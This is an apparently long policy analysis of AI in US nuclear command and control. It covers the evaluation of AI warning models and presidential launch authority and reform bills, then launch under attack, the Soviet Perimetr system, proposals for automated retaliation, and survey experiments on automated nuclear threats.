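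The military could test Long's claim by running a model alongside the current system without showing its results to the officers on duty. Evaluators would compare how often each raised a false alarm and whether both were wrong about the same events. Evaluators would also need to feed both systems simulated attacks, because a model can easily avoid false alarms by classifying almost everything as harmless.

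Serious false alarms are rare, so live testing alone would take too long. To be 95 percent confident that a model would cause fewer than one serious false alarm every ten years, evaluators would have to watch it run for about 30 years without one. Replaying old sensor recordings would be much faster, but it would be a fair test only if the developers had not trained the model on those recordings. Evaluators would also learn little from it about how the model performs with newer sensors or kinds of missile.

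Evaluators also need to test the people who would use the model. Participants at the Federation of American Scientists' February 2026 roundtable described AI models as "spiky", meaning very good at some tasks and unexpectedly bad at others. They wanted the government to measure how operators and software perform together in realistic conditions, including when an enemy tries to deceive the software. A model with fewer false alarms than today's system could still make the country less safe if officers stopped questioning its alarms.

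Long cites no test results to support the warning claim. The claim is plausible for a model that only sorts missile tracks, but much less certain for one that also judges whether an enemy is preparing to attack.

### Uses that could reduce nuclear risk

The roundtable included more than 60 people from government, industry, universities and other organisations. Participants thought it unhelpful to divide opinion into "pro-AI" and "anti-AI", because parts of NC3 already use AI and some uses could make nuclear war less likely. The Federation advises naming the function, the system and the human's role before judging the risk. CNA's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (2023), a study for the US State Department, also found that AI could increase or decrease nuclear risk.

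In *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control*, Sankaran (2019) proposed an AI adviser meant to reduce the risk of a mistaken launch. It would look for evidence that a warning was false and, if it found any, advise the president to hold back.

An AI adviser that looks for errors in attack warnings could mistake a real attack for a false alarm. The United States might then lose its land-based missiles, but it could still retaliate from submarines. A tool that estimates how likely an attack is could confirm one that was not happening, and the president might then start a nuclear war by mistake. The second mistake would be much worse, which is a good reason to build tools that look for errors instead.

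But even a tool built to encourage restraint could push a president towards launching. If the software searched for signs of a false alarm and found none, the president might feel more certain that the attack was real, even though the software may have missed a fault. An enemy could also try to make a real attack look like a malfunction. Testers would have to find out how much more confident leaders become when the tool finds nothing, and whether that confidence is justified.

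AI could also be used further from the president's decision. The Federation of American Scientists recommends starting with jobs such as maintenance, finding weaknesses in software, spotting unusual sensor readings, sorting satellite images and checking compliance with arms control agreements, with firebreaks to keep these tools out of riskier functions. The military may not start there. The Federation's *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* predicts that AI's role will grow first in early-warning sensors and decision support. Roundtable participants thought decision support could carry extreme risks.

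### What was publicly known by late 2026

There is little public information on how much American NC3 uses AI, and some of it seems contradictory. The head of STRATCOM told Congress in March 2026 that AI was "now integral" to the command's mission, yet in June Scharre and Depp judged that the Pentagon was giving nuclear uses lower priority. Both can be true, because much of STRATCOM's daily work is the planning and intelligence analysis that the Pentagon has put first. Scharre and Depp add that nuclear work continues, for example in cyber defence of NC3.

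Adm. Richard Correll, Cotton's successor, told STRATCOM's annual symposium that the Pentagon was integrating AI and autonomous systems while modernising NC3 and the nuclear forces, according to Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 31*. His statement is too general to place easily in Long's ranking.

The Defense Innovation Unit's September 2026 request to software companies, *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, asks for AI that can combine satellite images, radar, live video and classified reports into one picture of space and missile threats. New data must reach the display within five seconds, and preferably within two. The software must show its reasoning, its confidence and the origin of its data, which would help an officer question it. But it must also send results directly to other machines, and its alerts must support "analyst-in-the-loop,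 human-on-the-loop, or automated workflows". The buyer could therefore reduce the human role later without replacing the software.

The request does not mention nuclear warning, but warning systems could end up using the output of such software. In *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll*, Correll told senators before taking command that adding data from "non-traditional sensors" to the missile warning system was critical to the mission and would make warnings more accurate. If AI had already processed some of that data, a model could influence nuclear warning even though no one had approved it for nuclear command, control and communications.

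The strongest official pressure to adopt AI comes from the January 2026 strategy of the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Department of Defense. Secretary Pete Hegseth used it to order the department to become an "AI-first" force and to start seven projects to set the pace. One is to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support, and another is to give AI models to three million military and civilian staff at every level of classification. Each combatant command, including STRATCOM, had 30 days to choose at least three AI projects and appoint an officer to lead its adoption of AI.

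The strategy's public text neither mentions nuclear weapons nor exempts nuclear forces, although there is also a classified annex. Some of the public instructions fit badly with the careful approach that Long and the Federation recommend. Hegseth wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning the risk that a model will not behave as its users intend. The strategy lists testing and certification among the possible "blockers" to remove, and calls for the newest models to reach the forces within 30 days of their public release.

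Frequent updates would make a warning model very hard to evaluate, because every new version needs testing again. Evaluators could replay the same recordings each time, but operators would also have to learn how the new version's mistakes differed from those of the last one. Frequent updates may suit office software, where users can report a fault and wait for a correction.

The strategy leaves Congress room to set stricter rules. It creates a board that can waive the department's own requirements to speed up AI projects, but not requirements set by law. The Federation suggests that Congress use defence legislation to reinforce limits on AI in the most sensitive nuclear functions. If Congress also wrote a testing requirement into law, the board could not waive it.

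## The case for changing who can order a launch and how quickly

Even if a government kept AI out of NC3, its leader could still order a nuclear attack by mistake, in anger or in a hurry. The American president has sole authority, meaning nobody else has to agree to the order. Some analysts think giving one person this power and a few minutes to decide is more dangerous than AI.

A June 2026 commentary in AI Frontiers calls many efforts to keep AI away from nuclear weapons "purely symbolic". Its author would rather see governments limit weapons that leave leaders less time to think. He or she predicts that no government will hand the launch decision to a machine, because political leaders are too confident in their own judgement, voters would punish an elected leader who proposed it, and authoritarian rulers are even less willing to delegate. A study of more than 9,000 requests for AI projects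 from the Chinese military found none about nuclear decisions.

Boost-glide weapons, such as Russia's Avangard and China's DF-27, are the main example of weapons that could leave leaders less time to decide. A rocket carries a glider to high speed, and the glider then steers itself to the target using AI-enabled navigation. It can fly around sensors and defences, so the defender may detect it late, even though it is not much faster than an ordinary long-range missile. By one estimate, this could cut a decision window of 15 to 30 minutes to less than ten.

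That estimate makes the present situation look better than it is, because Blair's timetable already leaves the president only seven minutes to decide. Gliders would mainly worsen the information available to the president. Infrared satellites can detect the rocket that launches a glider, like any other large rocket. But because a glider flies lower than a missile, ground radars would detect it later, and its path would reveal less about its target. A president might get the first warning on time and then have to decide without radar confirmation.

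Arms control for hypersonic gliders would also be hard to arrange. New START, which covered Russia's Avangard glider, expired in February 2026, and nothing has replaced it. Even a complete ban on gliders would leave thousands of ordinary missiles with equally short flight times. A government can give itself more time without a treaty by changing its own rules about who must agree to a launch and how soon it has to happen.

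### What American law allows

The president's authority to order a nuclear launch comes from the Constitution and from practice. Article II makes the president commander-in-chief and Article I gives Congress the power to declare war, but neither mentions nuclear weapons. *Should Presidential Command Over Nuclear Launch Have Limitations?* (Whitlark, 2019) traces sole authority to the Second World War, when the decision to use the first atomic bombs fell to President Truman as commander-in-chief. According to *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* (Dumbacher), Truman put sole authority into practice partly as a safety measure, to limit what the generals could do. A non-public Pentagon instruction now calls the president "the sole authority for employing U.S. nuclear weapons", according to a report republished by The Republic of Agora (2025).

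Officers must obey lawful orders and refuse unlawful ones. The law of armed conflict applies to nuclear weapons as it does to other weapons, so an attack must be militarily necessary, must distinguish between military targets and civilians, and must not cause civilian harm out of proportion to its military value. In November 2017 the Senate held what Betts and Waxman (2018) describe as the first congressional hearing in 41 years on changing the president's launch authority. Gen. Robert Kehler, a former head of STRATCOM, testified that officers would refuse an unlawful order. When a senator asked what would happen then, Kehler said he did not know exactly (Senate Foreign Relations Committee, *Nuclear Weapons Authority*, 2017).

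In practice, refusal would be difficult. Military lawyers review the plans in advance, so an order to carry one out looks lawful when it arrives. But the lawyers can judge only the targets and weapons, because they cannot know whether the president will have a lawful reason to start a nuclear war. The launch crews do not know this either, because they receive a short coded message that gives no reasons. Blair, who served in a Minuteman crew in the 1970s, said in Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Q&A* that there was "really no latitude to question an order".

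Blair (2020) points out in *Loose Cannons* that the few advisers on the conference call with the president have no formal role in approving or confirming an order, and are badly placed to improvise a way of stopping one. An amendment that a member of the U.S. House of Representatives proposed in 2022 describes senior officials as able to verify an order but not veto it, and says they must comply with a lawful order or resign.

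Some officials have tried to create a veto over launch orders without clear legal authority to block one. Axios' *The danger of "sole authority" on nuclear weapons* recounts two cases. Near the end of Richard Nixon's presidency, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger asked officers to check with him if Nixon gave a launch order. In the last months of Donald Trump's first term, Gen. Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, called in officers from the Pentagon's war room to go over the launch procedures. Their actions suggest that experienced officials have feared a president's judgement, but neither president is known to have attempted a launch. These cases therefore don't establish that an impulsive leader is a greater danger than a faulty warning, whether it comes from a person, a sensor or a model.

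The war with Iran revived the fear in 2026. In May, Slovic and McDermott (2026), in *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'*, argued that Trump has psychological traits that could lead to an unwise use of nuclear weapons. In October, more than 200 organisations asked Congress to prevent a nuclear attack on Iran, according to Common Dreams' *200+ Global Groups Implore Congress to Prevent Trump Nuclear Attack on Iran* (2026). The year before, Trump had told the UN General Assembly that "we just can't ever use" nuclear weapons. An argument about one president's character is a weak basis for a permanent rule, because the rule has to work for future presidents too.

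### Who decides in other states

Launch procedures differ between nuclear states. According to War on the Rocks, almost every nuclear state claims to have some form of two-person rule, and many, unlike the United States, give an important role to a defence minister or the head of the general staff. The details are often secret, so the table gives the usual public understanding.

| State | Who can order nuclear use | Stated policy on first use |
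|---|---|---|
| Russia | The president. The defence minister and the chief of the general staff also have command briefcases, but it is unclear whether either must agree | Allows it in some circumstances |
| China | The chairman of the Central Military Commission, who is also the Communist Party leader | Rules it out |
| United Kingdom | The prime minister | Does not rule it out |
| France | The president | Does not rule it out |
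| India | A political council that the prime minister chairs | Rules it out, with an exception for biological or chemical attack |
| Pakistan | A command authority of ministers and military chiefs that the prime minister chairs | Does not rule it out |

A formal committee does not guarantee a real check. Members who owe their jobs to the leader may simply agree, and if the generals dominate, the committee's civilian chair may have little control. China may be moving towards more concentrated power. Under what AI Frontiers calls the "Chairman Responsibility System", one man holds the authority to launch.

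British and French leaders also have broad personal authority, but they face less pressure to use it quickly. Britain's nuclear weapons are all on submarines, and France's are on submarines and aircraft, so neither country has missiles in silos that it must launch before an attack destroys them. Sole authority and a short deadline are therefore separate problems.

### Certification by other officials

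American reformers mostly want to restrict first use, in which the president starts the nuclear exchange and can usually choose when. They are more reluctant to restrict retaliation. Launch under attack falls between the two, because the president launches in response to a warning, before any enemy weapon has exploded.

*Safeguarding Nuclear Launch Procedures* (Betts and Waxman, 2017) proposed checks on a president's order to use nuclear weapons first. The defense secretary would certify that the order was valid, meaning that it came from the president, and the attorney general would certify that it was legal. Either could appoint a deputy to do this. Two bills in the current Congress would set other conditions: Rep. Scott Peters's *Nuclear First-Strike Security Act of 2025* and Sen. Ed Markey's *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025*.

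| Proposal | First use | Launch under attack | After a nuclear explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betts and Waxman | Two officials certify that the order is valid and legal | Not the target of the proposal | Not the target of the proposal |
| Peters's bill | The defense secretary certifies to five congressional leaders that the decision is valid and legal | No certification | No certification |
| Markey's bill | Congress declares war and expressly authorises the strike | Unclear | The president can act once two officials confirm the strike |

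Nobody on a launch crew acts alone, and Betts and Waxman's check would extend that principle to the president. They argue that it would also protect against some dangers unrelated to the president's character, such as a rogue aide with the nuclear football, a hacker, or a malfunction that imitates a presidential order.

Certifying that an order is legal is different from agreeing with it. An attorney general who thought an attack lawful but disastrous would still have to certify it. A consent rule would let the second official refuse for any reason. In *No President Should Have Absolute Authority to Launch Nuclear Weapons*, Wright (2017) favours having a small group decide, and reformers have suggested the vice president and the speaker of the House, who are next in line for the presidency.

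The choice of official whose approval is required for a launch matters because presidents can dismiss cabinet members. If the defense secretary refused, the president could fire them and turn to a more willing deputy. This would take time and create witnesses, which might stop an impulsive order but would not stop a determined president for long. The president cannot fire the vice president or the speaker of the House. However, giving the speaker a veto would involve a member of Congress in military command, and the courts might find that this violates the separation of powers.

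Whitlark opposes adding any of these officials to the launch process because extra steps cause delay, and an enemy that expects delay may doubt that the United States would respond at all. Whitlark also thinks the steps may be unnecessary, since military lawyers and commanders already take part in planning. The objection about delay is much stronger for retaliation than for first use. A president who is considering a nuclear strike in a losing conventional war can wait ten minutes for two phone calls. The hard case is when intelligence indicates that an enemy is about to launch, because ten minutes might matter then.

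The officials would also have to be reachable. Blair found that key advisers often failed to join emergency conferences in time. A deputy who is always on duty could solve this problem, but a relatively junior official would find it harder to refuse the president than a cabinet member would. The military could measure how long certification takes by including it in exercises, some of them held while the certifying official is asleep or on a plane.

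Betts and Waxman have a reasonable answer to the constitutional objection. Their procedure would check that an order is genuine and lawful, as the law already requires it to be. It would not let a subordinate overrule a lawful command. A president could adopt it simply by changing the Pentagon's procedures, but the next president, or the same one in a crisis, could cancel it just as easily.

Peters's bill would put certification into law, but it would assign both of Betts and Waxman's checks to the defense secretary and leave out the attorney general. The secretary would have to send the certificate to five congressional leaders no more than seven days before the strike. The bill sets no minimum notice, so the certificate could arrive minutes before the strike, and the leaders could not block the attack.

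The bill makes a broad exception for launching on warning. It applies when American warning systems have detected even a single missile, nuclear or not, on course to hit the United States or an ally. A conventional North Korean missile heading for Japan would remove the need for certification. The bill also leaves the president free to act alone on a report from the warning system, which is when a false alarm would do the most harm.

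### A vote of Congress

Markey's bill would forbid spending federal money on a first-use strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorised the strike. Chandler, in *Make Us Safer and Curb the Imperial Presidency*, also wants to give Congress authority over first strikes. The constitutional argument is that Congress has the power to declare war, and few acts of war could be larger than starting a nuclear war.

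The bill's effect on retaliation is less clear. It defines first use as any nuclear attack before the defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs have confirmed to the president that "there has been a nuclear strike" on the United States or an ally. If missiles in flight do not count as a strike, the bill would prohibit launch under attack. Even after a city had been destroyed, the president could not lawfully retaliate until both officials had confirmed it, and either might be dead or out of contact. A clause letting deputies act in their place, like Betts and Waxman's, would fix that problem, but Congress would still have to decide explicitly whether to allow launch under attack.

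The definition of first use also affects how the president could respond to non-nuclear attacks. *Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, a law journal article, counts a nuclear response to a chemical or biological attack, or to a conventional attack that threatens the state's existence, as "second use". Under both bills, the same response would be first use and would need Congress's approval. People who agree that Congress should control first use could still disagree about whether the president should need its permission to respond with nuclear weapons to a nerve gas attack.

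Critics object most strongly to requiring a vote in Congress because its 535 members are slow, argue in public and leak. A debate over a planned strike would warn the enemy, who might then attack first. Whitlark doubts that a president could get approval from today's Congress even with unlimited time. Reformers can reply that if a president cannot persuade Congress to start a nuclear war, the country probably should not start one. Congress could also authorise nuclear use when it declares war, which would preserve some secrecy about timing.

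Limits on the president's power to order a launch may worry allies. Several governments have chosen not to build nuclear weapons because the United States promises to defend them, if necessary by using nuclear weapons first. Dumbacher reports that they want that commitment to continue. If first use required a vote, an ally such as South Korea might doubt that Congress would agree and consider building its own nuclear weapons. Certification by two officials would cause much less doubt, because an enemy could hardly count on both of them refusing to support an ally under attack.

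Supporters of the present system can also point to its record, but that record is weak evidence about first-use checks. Duke University's *The Danger of Tampering with America's Nuclear Command and Control System* (2017) introduces a reply to Betts and Waxman by noting that the system has helped deter nuclear use for more than seventy years. No president in that time ordered a nuclear strike, so the record can't show whether requiring a second signature would have weakened deterrence or prevented a disaster.

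Another difficulty is that a president can wage war despite opposition from Congress, as the Iran war shows. Trump ordered the February 2026 attack without approval from Congress, as Mascaro (2026) reported in *War powers debate intensifies after Trump orders attack on Iran*. In June the House voted 215 to 208, and the Senate 50 to 48, to order American troops out. The war continued because the resolution did not have the force of law, according to *Hold Fast* (The Steady State and Curlee, 2026). Whitlark had warned in 2019 that presidents usually find a way around such limits.

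Markey's bill would probably have its greatest effect on officers, who could cite a clear statute when they refused an order. But a president might have a legal opinion declaring the statute unconstitutional, and the officers in the war room would have minutes to decide which to follow. A technical control would be more reliable. If crews could not unlock their missiles without a second code from the certifying official, nobody would need the courage to disobey. However, a lost code could also prevent a legitimate launch.

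Neither bill is close to passing. Markey's has seven sponsors and, as of March 2026, had not moved since its referral to committee in January 2025, according to BillTrack50. The House version, from Rep. Ted Lieu, was also still in committee in May, according to wtfvote.us' *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025*. Peters's bill was still in committee in September, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 3564 (119th) Passage Likelihood*. All of them will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027. Support in Congress appears to have shrunk since 2019, when an earlier version of the Markey–Lieu bill had 82 co-sponsors in the House and 13 in the Senate.

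The public is more sympathetic. Dumbacher cites a poll in which 61 percent of Americans were uncomfortable with the president's sole authority to order a launch. But presidents rarely sign bills that limit their own power, and Congress needs two-thirds of both houses to override a veto. Some members of Congress want to move in the opposite direction. An amendment in the U.S. House of Representatives (2021) would have stopped a president from adopting a no-first-use policy until the defense secretary sent Congress a certification.

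Whitlark's alternatives would not restrict the launch order. Congress could demand regular peacetime discussions of nuclear plans and make funding for new weapons depend on them. The government could also educate and train leaders better. If a president loses the capacity to govern, Whitlark points to the 25th Amendment, which lets the vice president and a majority of the cabinet transfer power. These measures might improve a president's judgement or remove a president who is visibly ill, but a cabinet could not meet and vote in the few minutes it takes to carry out a launch order.

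### Launch under attack

None of the checks on first use would prevent a president from retaliating against an attack that was not happening. The risk is greatest with launch under attack, because the president has to act on sensor reports alone.

The pressure to launch quickly comes mainly from missiles in silos. The United States has about 400 Minuteman missiles at fixed, known sites. Accurate warheads could destroy them in the ground, so the only way to use them would be to launch them before the warheads arrive. Submarines at sea are hidden, and bombers can take off on warning and turn back if it proves false, but nobody can recall a missile after launch.

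An attack that could destroy most of the silos would take about 800 warheads, since planners commonly assume two for each silo. Gebara (2026) told a House subcommittee in April that China has a little over 600 warheads in total and is on course to have more than 1,000 by 2030. So for now, only Russia could attempt such an attack.

American policy already allows the president to wait. The Biden administration confirmed in 2022 that the country does not need to rely on launch under attack, because enough of its forces would survive to strike back. But the procedures still encourage a quick launch. Under time pressure, the president hears a short briefing about how to respond from officers who have practised responding. Blair described a system that could "steamroll" the president into giving the order. *Why No Leader Should Have a Nuclear Trigger* (Perkovich, 2025), a review of the film *A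 House of Dynamite*, notes that the options presented to the president in the film do not include making no immediate nuclear response, so the president has to think of it unprompted.

Giving up the option would have drawbacks beyond the possible loss of silos and command posts in a full Russian attack. The United States would lose the chance to limit damage to itself by hitting Russian missiles that had not yet been fired, which strategists call damage limitation. An enemy might also be more tempted to strike first, although it would still have to expect retaliation from the submarines.

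Perkovich questions the value of damage limitation, since nobody would celebrate a fast counterstrike that reduced American deaths from 100 million to 50 million. The counterstrike might also fail, because the enemy could fire its remaining missiles when it saw the strike coming. The Pentagon may be moving partly toward this view. According to a report described in the Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026), Elbridge Colby, who leads the current review of nuclear strategy, wants to give damage limitation less emphasis without necessarily dropping it. That would weaken one of the main reasons for launching quickly. But Adm. Correll told reporters in August that declaratory policy had not changed and that the department was looking at "expanding options" for the president, according to Breaking Defense (2026).

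The main benefit of waiting for warheads to arrive before retaliating is that a false alarm can no longer start a nuclear war by itself. If the attack is real, the president can learn its source and size before choosing a response. Waiting protects against a failed sensor, a misread exercise or an AI model's mistake, so it would be useful whatever a government decided about AI. It would also give the president time to consult a second official about retaliation, which is nearly impossible in seven minutes.

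Reformers have suggested several ways to gain this time:

- **Riding out the attack.** The president decides in advance not to launch on warning. A president could do this privately and leave the enemy guessing, which would keep most of the deterrent effect. But a private decision binds nobody else, and the president might abandon it when the warning came.
- **Deciding under attack.** The president orders retaliation during the warning but tells the forces to wait until a set hour. If the alarm proves false, communications should still work and the president can cancel. If the attack is real and kills the president, the order stands. Silo-based missiles could still be lost while waiting, and a cancellation that failed to reach a submarine would be catastrophic. Dumbacher thinks problems with deterrence and reassuring allies make the military unlikely to adopt it.
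- **Taking the missiles off alert.** Wright argues that this removes the reason for sole authority, since a group would have time to decide, and that the United States should not wait for Russia to do the same. The danger is a race to put missiles back on alert during a crisis, when each side might take the other's preparations for an attack.
- **Removing silo-based missiles.** Chandler proposes eliminating the land-based force. This would end the pressure to use it or lose it permanently. But an attacker would no longer need hundreds of warheads to destroy most American weapons outside the submarines at sea, and the country would depend much more on those submarines staying hidden.

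Riding out an attack is the easiest of these changes to start, because it needs no new equipment, treaty or law. The president could make it more than a private intention by ordering STRATCOM to put "wait" on the list of options and practise it in every exercise. Before any president could safely rely on this choice, the government would need to settle succession and delegated authority so that it could still retaliate if the president died while waiting.

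A US decision would not remove the same pressure on other governments. Gebara described China as shifting towards launching on warning, and Wright considered Russia's early-warning system weak enough to increase the risk of a mistaken launch. If the United States kept fewer missiles ready to strike Russian and Chinese silos at short notice, those governments would have somewhat less reason to fear losing their silo-based missiles. But they would still have to worry about American submarines, some of which can fire from much closer than the Minuteman fields.

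## The case for automated retaliation and the human alternatives

Waiting for warheads to land before deciding how to respond works only if someone survives to give the order and can still send it. An enemy could aim its first missiles at the leader, the command posts and the communications links, an attack strategists call decapitation. If it succeeded, the victim might never fire its remaining weapons. A government that fears decapitation has a reason to launch on warning, to strike first, or to build a machine that can retaliate when nobody is left in command.

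Soviet leaders began to fear an attack that would leave them too little time to order retaliation in the late 1970s, when NATO was preparing to put Pershing II missiles in Europe, according to David Hoffman, who wrote a history of the period (interview in Daily Kos, 2009). Gen. Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet missile forces, was interviewed for *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, a Pentagon study (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995). He said that satellites could detect an American launch about 30 minutes before impact and that radar would confirm it about 14 minutes before. An order took 13 seconds to reach the launch sites, so the leaders had more than ten minutes to decide. Missiles based in Europe would have left them much less time.

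Viktor Surikov, a weapons designer, told Hines and colleagues that well-informed Soviet leaders preferred to strike first in a crisis because they doubted that their missiles and communications would survive an attack well enough for them to retaliate.

### How Perimetr works

The Soviet Union's solution was Perimetr, which Western writers often call the Dead Hand. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from a few interviews and books. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a book chapter that draws on them, gives three conditions for retaliating without the leader:

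1. The leader has authorised this kind of retaliation in advance, probably early in the conflict.
2. Sensors have recorded nuclear explosions on national territory, for example from their seismic waves.
3. The command system has confirmed that it has lost contact with the leader.

Officers at the central command post, or at a reserve one, can then order a launch with their own codes. If the enemy has destroyed the normal communications, Perimetr sends the order by launching special command rockets, which broadcast it and the unlock codes for 20 to 50 minutes as they fly over the missile fields. Missiles in silos can respond to the signal without action by their crews. Submarines and bombers can probably receive it too.

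The system therefore still depends on a leader to give permission and on officers to give the order. The designers originally planned a version without the officers. The leader could have activated Perimetr at the first sign of an attack, and the rockets would have launched by themselves unless a stop order arrived within a set time. According to the chapter, the Soviet Union apparently never deployed this version, because planners worried they might be unable to stop it.

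Former Soviet officials disagree about whether the Soviet Union deployed an automatic launch trigger. In December 1992 Korobushin said that a combination of light, radioactivity and pressure would set off the rockets, with "no need for anyone to push a button", but that the system stayed off except in a crisis. Nine months later Surikov said that he and his staff had designed the trigger, but the chief of the General Staff had rejected it on Korobushin's advice. Another general, Andrian Danilevich, said the Soviets had found automatic systems too dangerous and stopped developing them. Burr and Savranskaya (2009), in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, note that several other interviewees said the trigger was deployed.

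Ryabikhin (2019) reports in *Russia’s NC3 and Early Warning Systems* that the commander of Russia's missile forces confirmed in 2011 that Perimetr was still on duty. Ryabikhin also mentions claims that AI software runs the system, but describes them as unconfirmed.

If the chapter is right, Perimetr is less automatic than its nickname suggests. It still relies on officers to launch, and its sensors stop them from doing so before a nuclear weapon has exploded or while the leader can still be reached. A false missile warning could not set it off. It might make leaders more patient, because they could respond to an ambiguous warning by activating the system and waiting. But if the leader had already given permission, a single nuclear explosion during a crisis, perhaps an accidental one, and a communications failure could satisfy all three conditions. The officers in the bunker would then have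 to work out what had happened.

A secret system also cannot deter an adversary who does not know it exists. The Independent reported in October 1993 that Bruce Blair had just made the Dead Hand, or Perimetr, public, and that other specialists thought his account unlikely but possible. According to an extract published by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, when a journalist told former CIA director James Woolsey years later that the Soviets had built such a device, he replied, "I hope to God the Soviets were more sensible than that." The system probably reassured Soviet leaders more than it frightened American ones.

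### The proposal for an American system

Lowther and McGiffin (2019) argued in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* that the United States might need an automated system of its own. They feared that new weapons would leave the president too little time. A hypersonic cruise missile might arrive six minutes after launch, and radar might miss a stealthy one.

Lowther and McGiffin considered three other responses. The United States could build forces that would survive a first strike, for instance by putting missiles on trucks and trains. It could strike first when intelligence showed that an attack was imminent. Or it could station nuclear missiles close to its rivals, so that the rivals faced the same short warning and had a reason to negotiate. Lowther and McGiffin saw serious drawbacks in all three and proposed AI as a fourth option. The president would decide in advance how to respond to various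 attacks. Software would then detect an attack, choose the matching response and order it.

The American system would go much further than Perimetr, as Lowther and McGiffin acknowledge. Perimetr can be used only after nuclear explosions and the loss of the leader. The American system would act on its own assessment of an incoming attack, possibly while the president was alive and reachable. A convincing false alarm could therefore start a nuclear war with no one able to stop it. The software would not need this power to protect against decapitation, because it could wait until the president was dead.

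Lowther and McGiffin are also less committed to the idea than their article's title suggests. They write that AI's failures are "numerous" and that nuclear war gives a model no chance to learn by repetition. They say their main concern is the shrinking decision time, whichever solution the country chooses.

O'Brien (2019) replied in *Whither Skynet* that the new weapons had not changed the balance much. Over long distances, Russia's Avangard glider is slower than an ordinary missile. Russia's nuclear-powered torpedo, Poseidon, threatens coastal cities and ports but could not reach STRATCOM's headquarters in Nebraska. Cruise missiles fired from submarines have already been able to threaten Washington for decades.

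O'Brien also argued that an enemy would feed false information to an automated system before a war and attack its sensors and communications once the war began. AI has improved a lot since 2019, but a better model would still depend on data that the enemy could falsify or block.

### Whether automated threats are more effective

A state might also automate its nuclear forces to frighten others into giving way. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, warned in August that this could help an aggressor. A threat to use nuclear weapons against another nuclear state is normally hard to believe because carrying it out would be suicidal, but that would not stop a computer from launching. Handing the decision to a computer is like throwing the steering wheel out of the car in a game of chicken, so that the other driver has to swerve.

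The evidence in *Delegating Destruction*, which Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) published in January, comes from three survey experiments. Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and that Vladimir Putin had threatened to fire at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against the invading troops. In one version Putin kept control of the launch decision, while in the other an AI system would launch automatically if Russian sensors detected NATO missiles or aircraft. Both versions said that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order.

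In the two public surveys, each person read one version, chosen at random. The second survey softened the wording by leaving out a sentence that said a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. The members of Parliament (MPs) read both versions, in random order, because there were too few to split into groups.

| Effect of automating the threat | 800 UK citizens, 2023 | About 1,060 UK citizens, 2024 | 117 MPs, 2024 |
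|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance that Russia would carry it out | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No difference, about 39% in both versions |
| Support for using force against the Russian troops anyway | Lower | No significant difference | About 9 points lower |
| Estimated chance of an accidental launch | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

In the first survey, the share of people who strongly opposed using force rose from 10.9 to 20 percent when the threat was automated, but between 42 and 47 percent still supported using force, depending on the version. The automated threat did not significantly increase support for military spending or for keeping British nuclear weapons. On this evidence, automating the threat would hurt the aggressor less than Schwartz and Horowitz had expected.

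The MPs' answers are puzzling because they were less willing to fight when the threat was automated, although they thought a nuclear attack no more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs felt less sure of their estimates, or thought voters would more easily forgive them for backing down from a machine. MPs who saw both versions may instead have guessed what the researchers were comparing. Schwartz and Horowitz cite research that such designs are usually sound, but a nine-point difference among 117 MPs is only about ten people. The August article's opening summary says that automated threats were more credible and made respondents more willing to back down, which fits the first survey better than the other two.

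Each member of the public read a randomly assigned version, so the difference in their answers is good evidence that the wording caused it. It is much weaker evidence of what a prime minister would do. A real leader would have advisers, allies and several days of bargaining with Moscow, and would be responsible for the consequences. The leader would also have to find out whether the system existed, whether it was switched on and whether Putin could secretly switch it off. The experiment removed most of that doubt by telling participants that intelligence agencies had confirmed the threat.

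Public attitudes may still influence leaders. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use* (2025) reports an experiment with British parliamentarians and with British and American government employees. Public support made them more willing to endorse using nuclear weapons first against a country without them. Public support for backing down could similarly make it easier for a prime minister to do so.

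None of the surveys tested whether automated retaliation deters a first strike, which is the purpose of Perimetr and the American proposal. The surveys also tested automation on only one side. If NATO automated its response too, neither side could back down.

### Human ways to guarantee retaliation

If enough nuclear weapons survive an attack, nobody has to replace a dead leader within minutes. Lowther and McGiffin object that relying on surviving weapons means accepting many American deaths in the first strike, possibly including the country's leaders, but automated retaliation would probably not save those people either. The more serious problem is that American submarines cannot fire without unlock codes from a command centre, so the government also has to protect someone who can give the order and a way to send it.

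Burr (2025), a historian of American nuclear policy, writes that President Eisenhower and Vice President Nixon agreed Nixon would take over the president's powers if Eisenhower were incapacitated. Since Jimmy Carter's presidency, the vice president has also had a military aide with a nuclear football. But even the death or injury of one person has caused confusion. When John Kennedy was shot in 1963, the officer with the football was at the back of the motorcade, and the Pentagon worried about where he was. When Ronald Reagan was shot in 1981, the aide with the football was left behind at the hotel, and Reagan's identifying card later turned up in a shoe. In January 2021, a mob came close to Vice President Pence while an officer carried the football down a staircase behind him.

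An attack on Washington could kill the president and several successors at once, leaving the military unsure which survivor was now president. Keeping some successors outside the capital helps, but only if they have secure communications, know the procedures and can prove who they are. If two people claimed the presidency, officers would need a rule for deciding whom to obey.

*Airborne command posts.* An aircraft is harder to target than a bunker and can relay orders after the command posts on the ground are gone. O'Brien suggests giving the president's next plane the ability to refuel in the air, to allow extra hours to decide. The president or a successor would still have to reach a plane before the missiles arrived, and the officers aboard have no authority to launch unless someone has given it to them. An enemy may also misread the preparations. Korobushin listed America's flying command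 posts among the signs that had convinced Soviet officers that the United States was preparing to attack.
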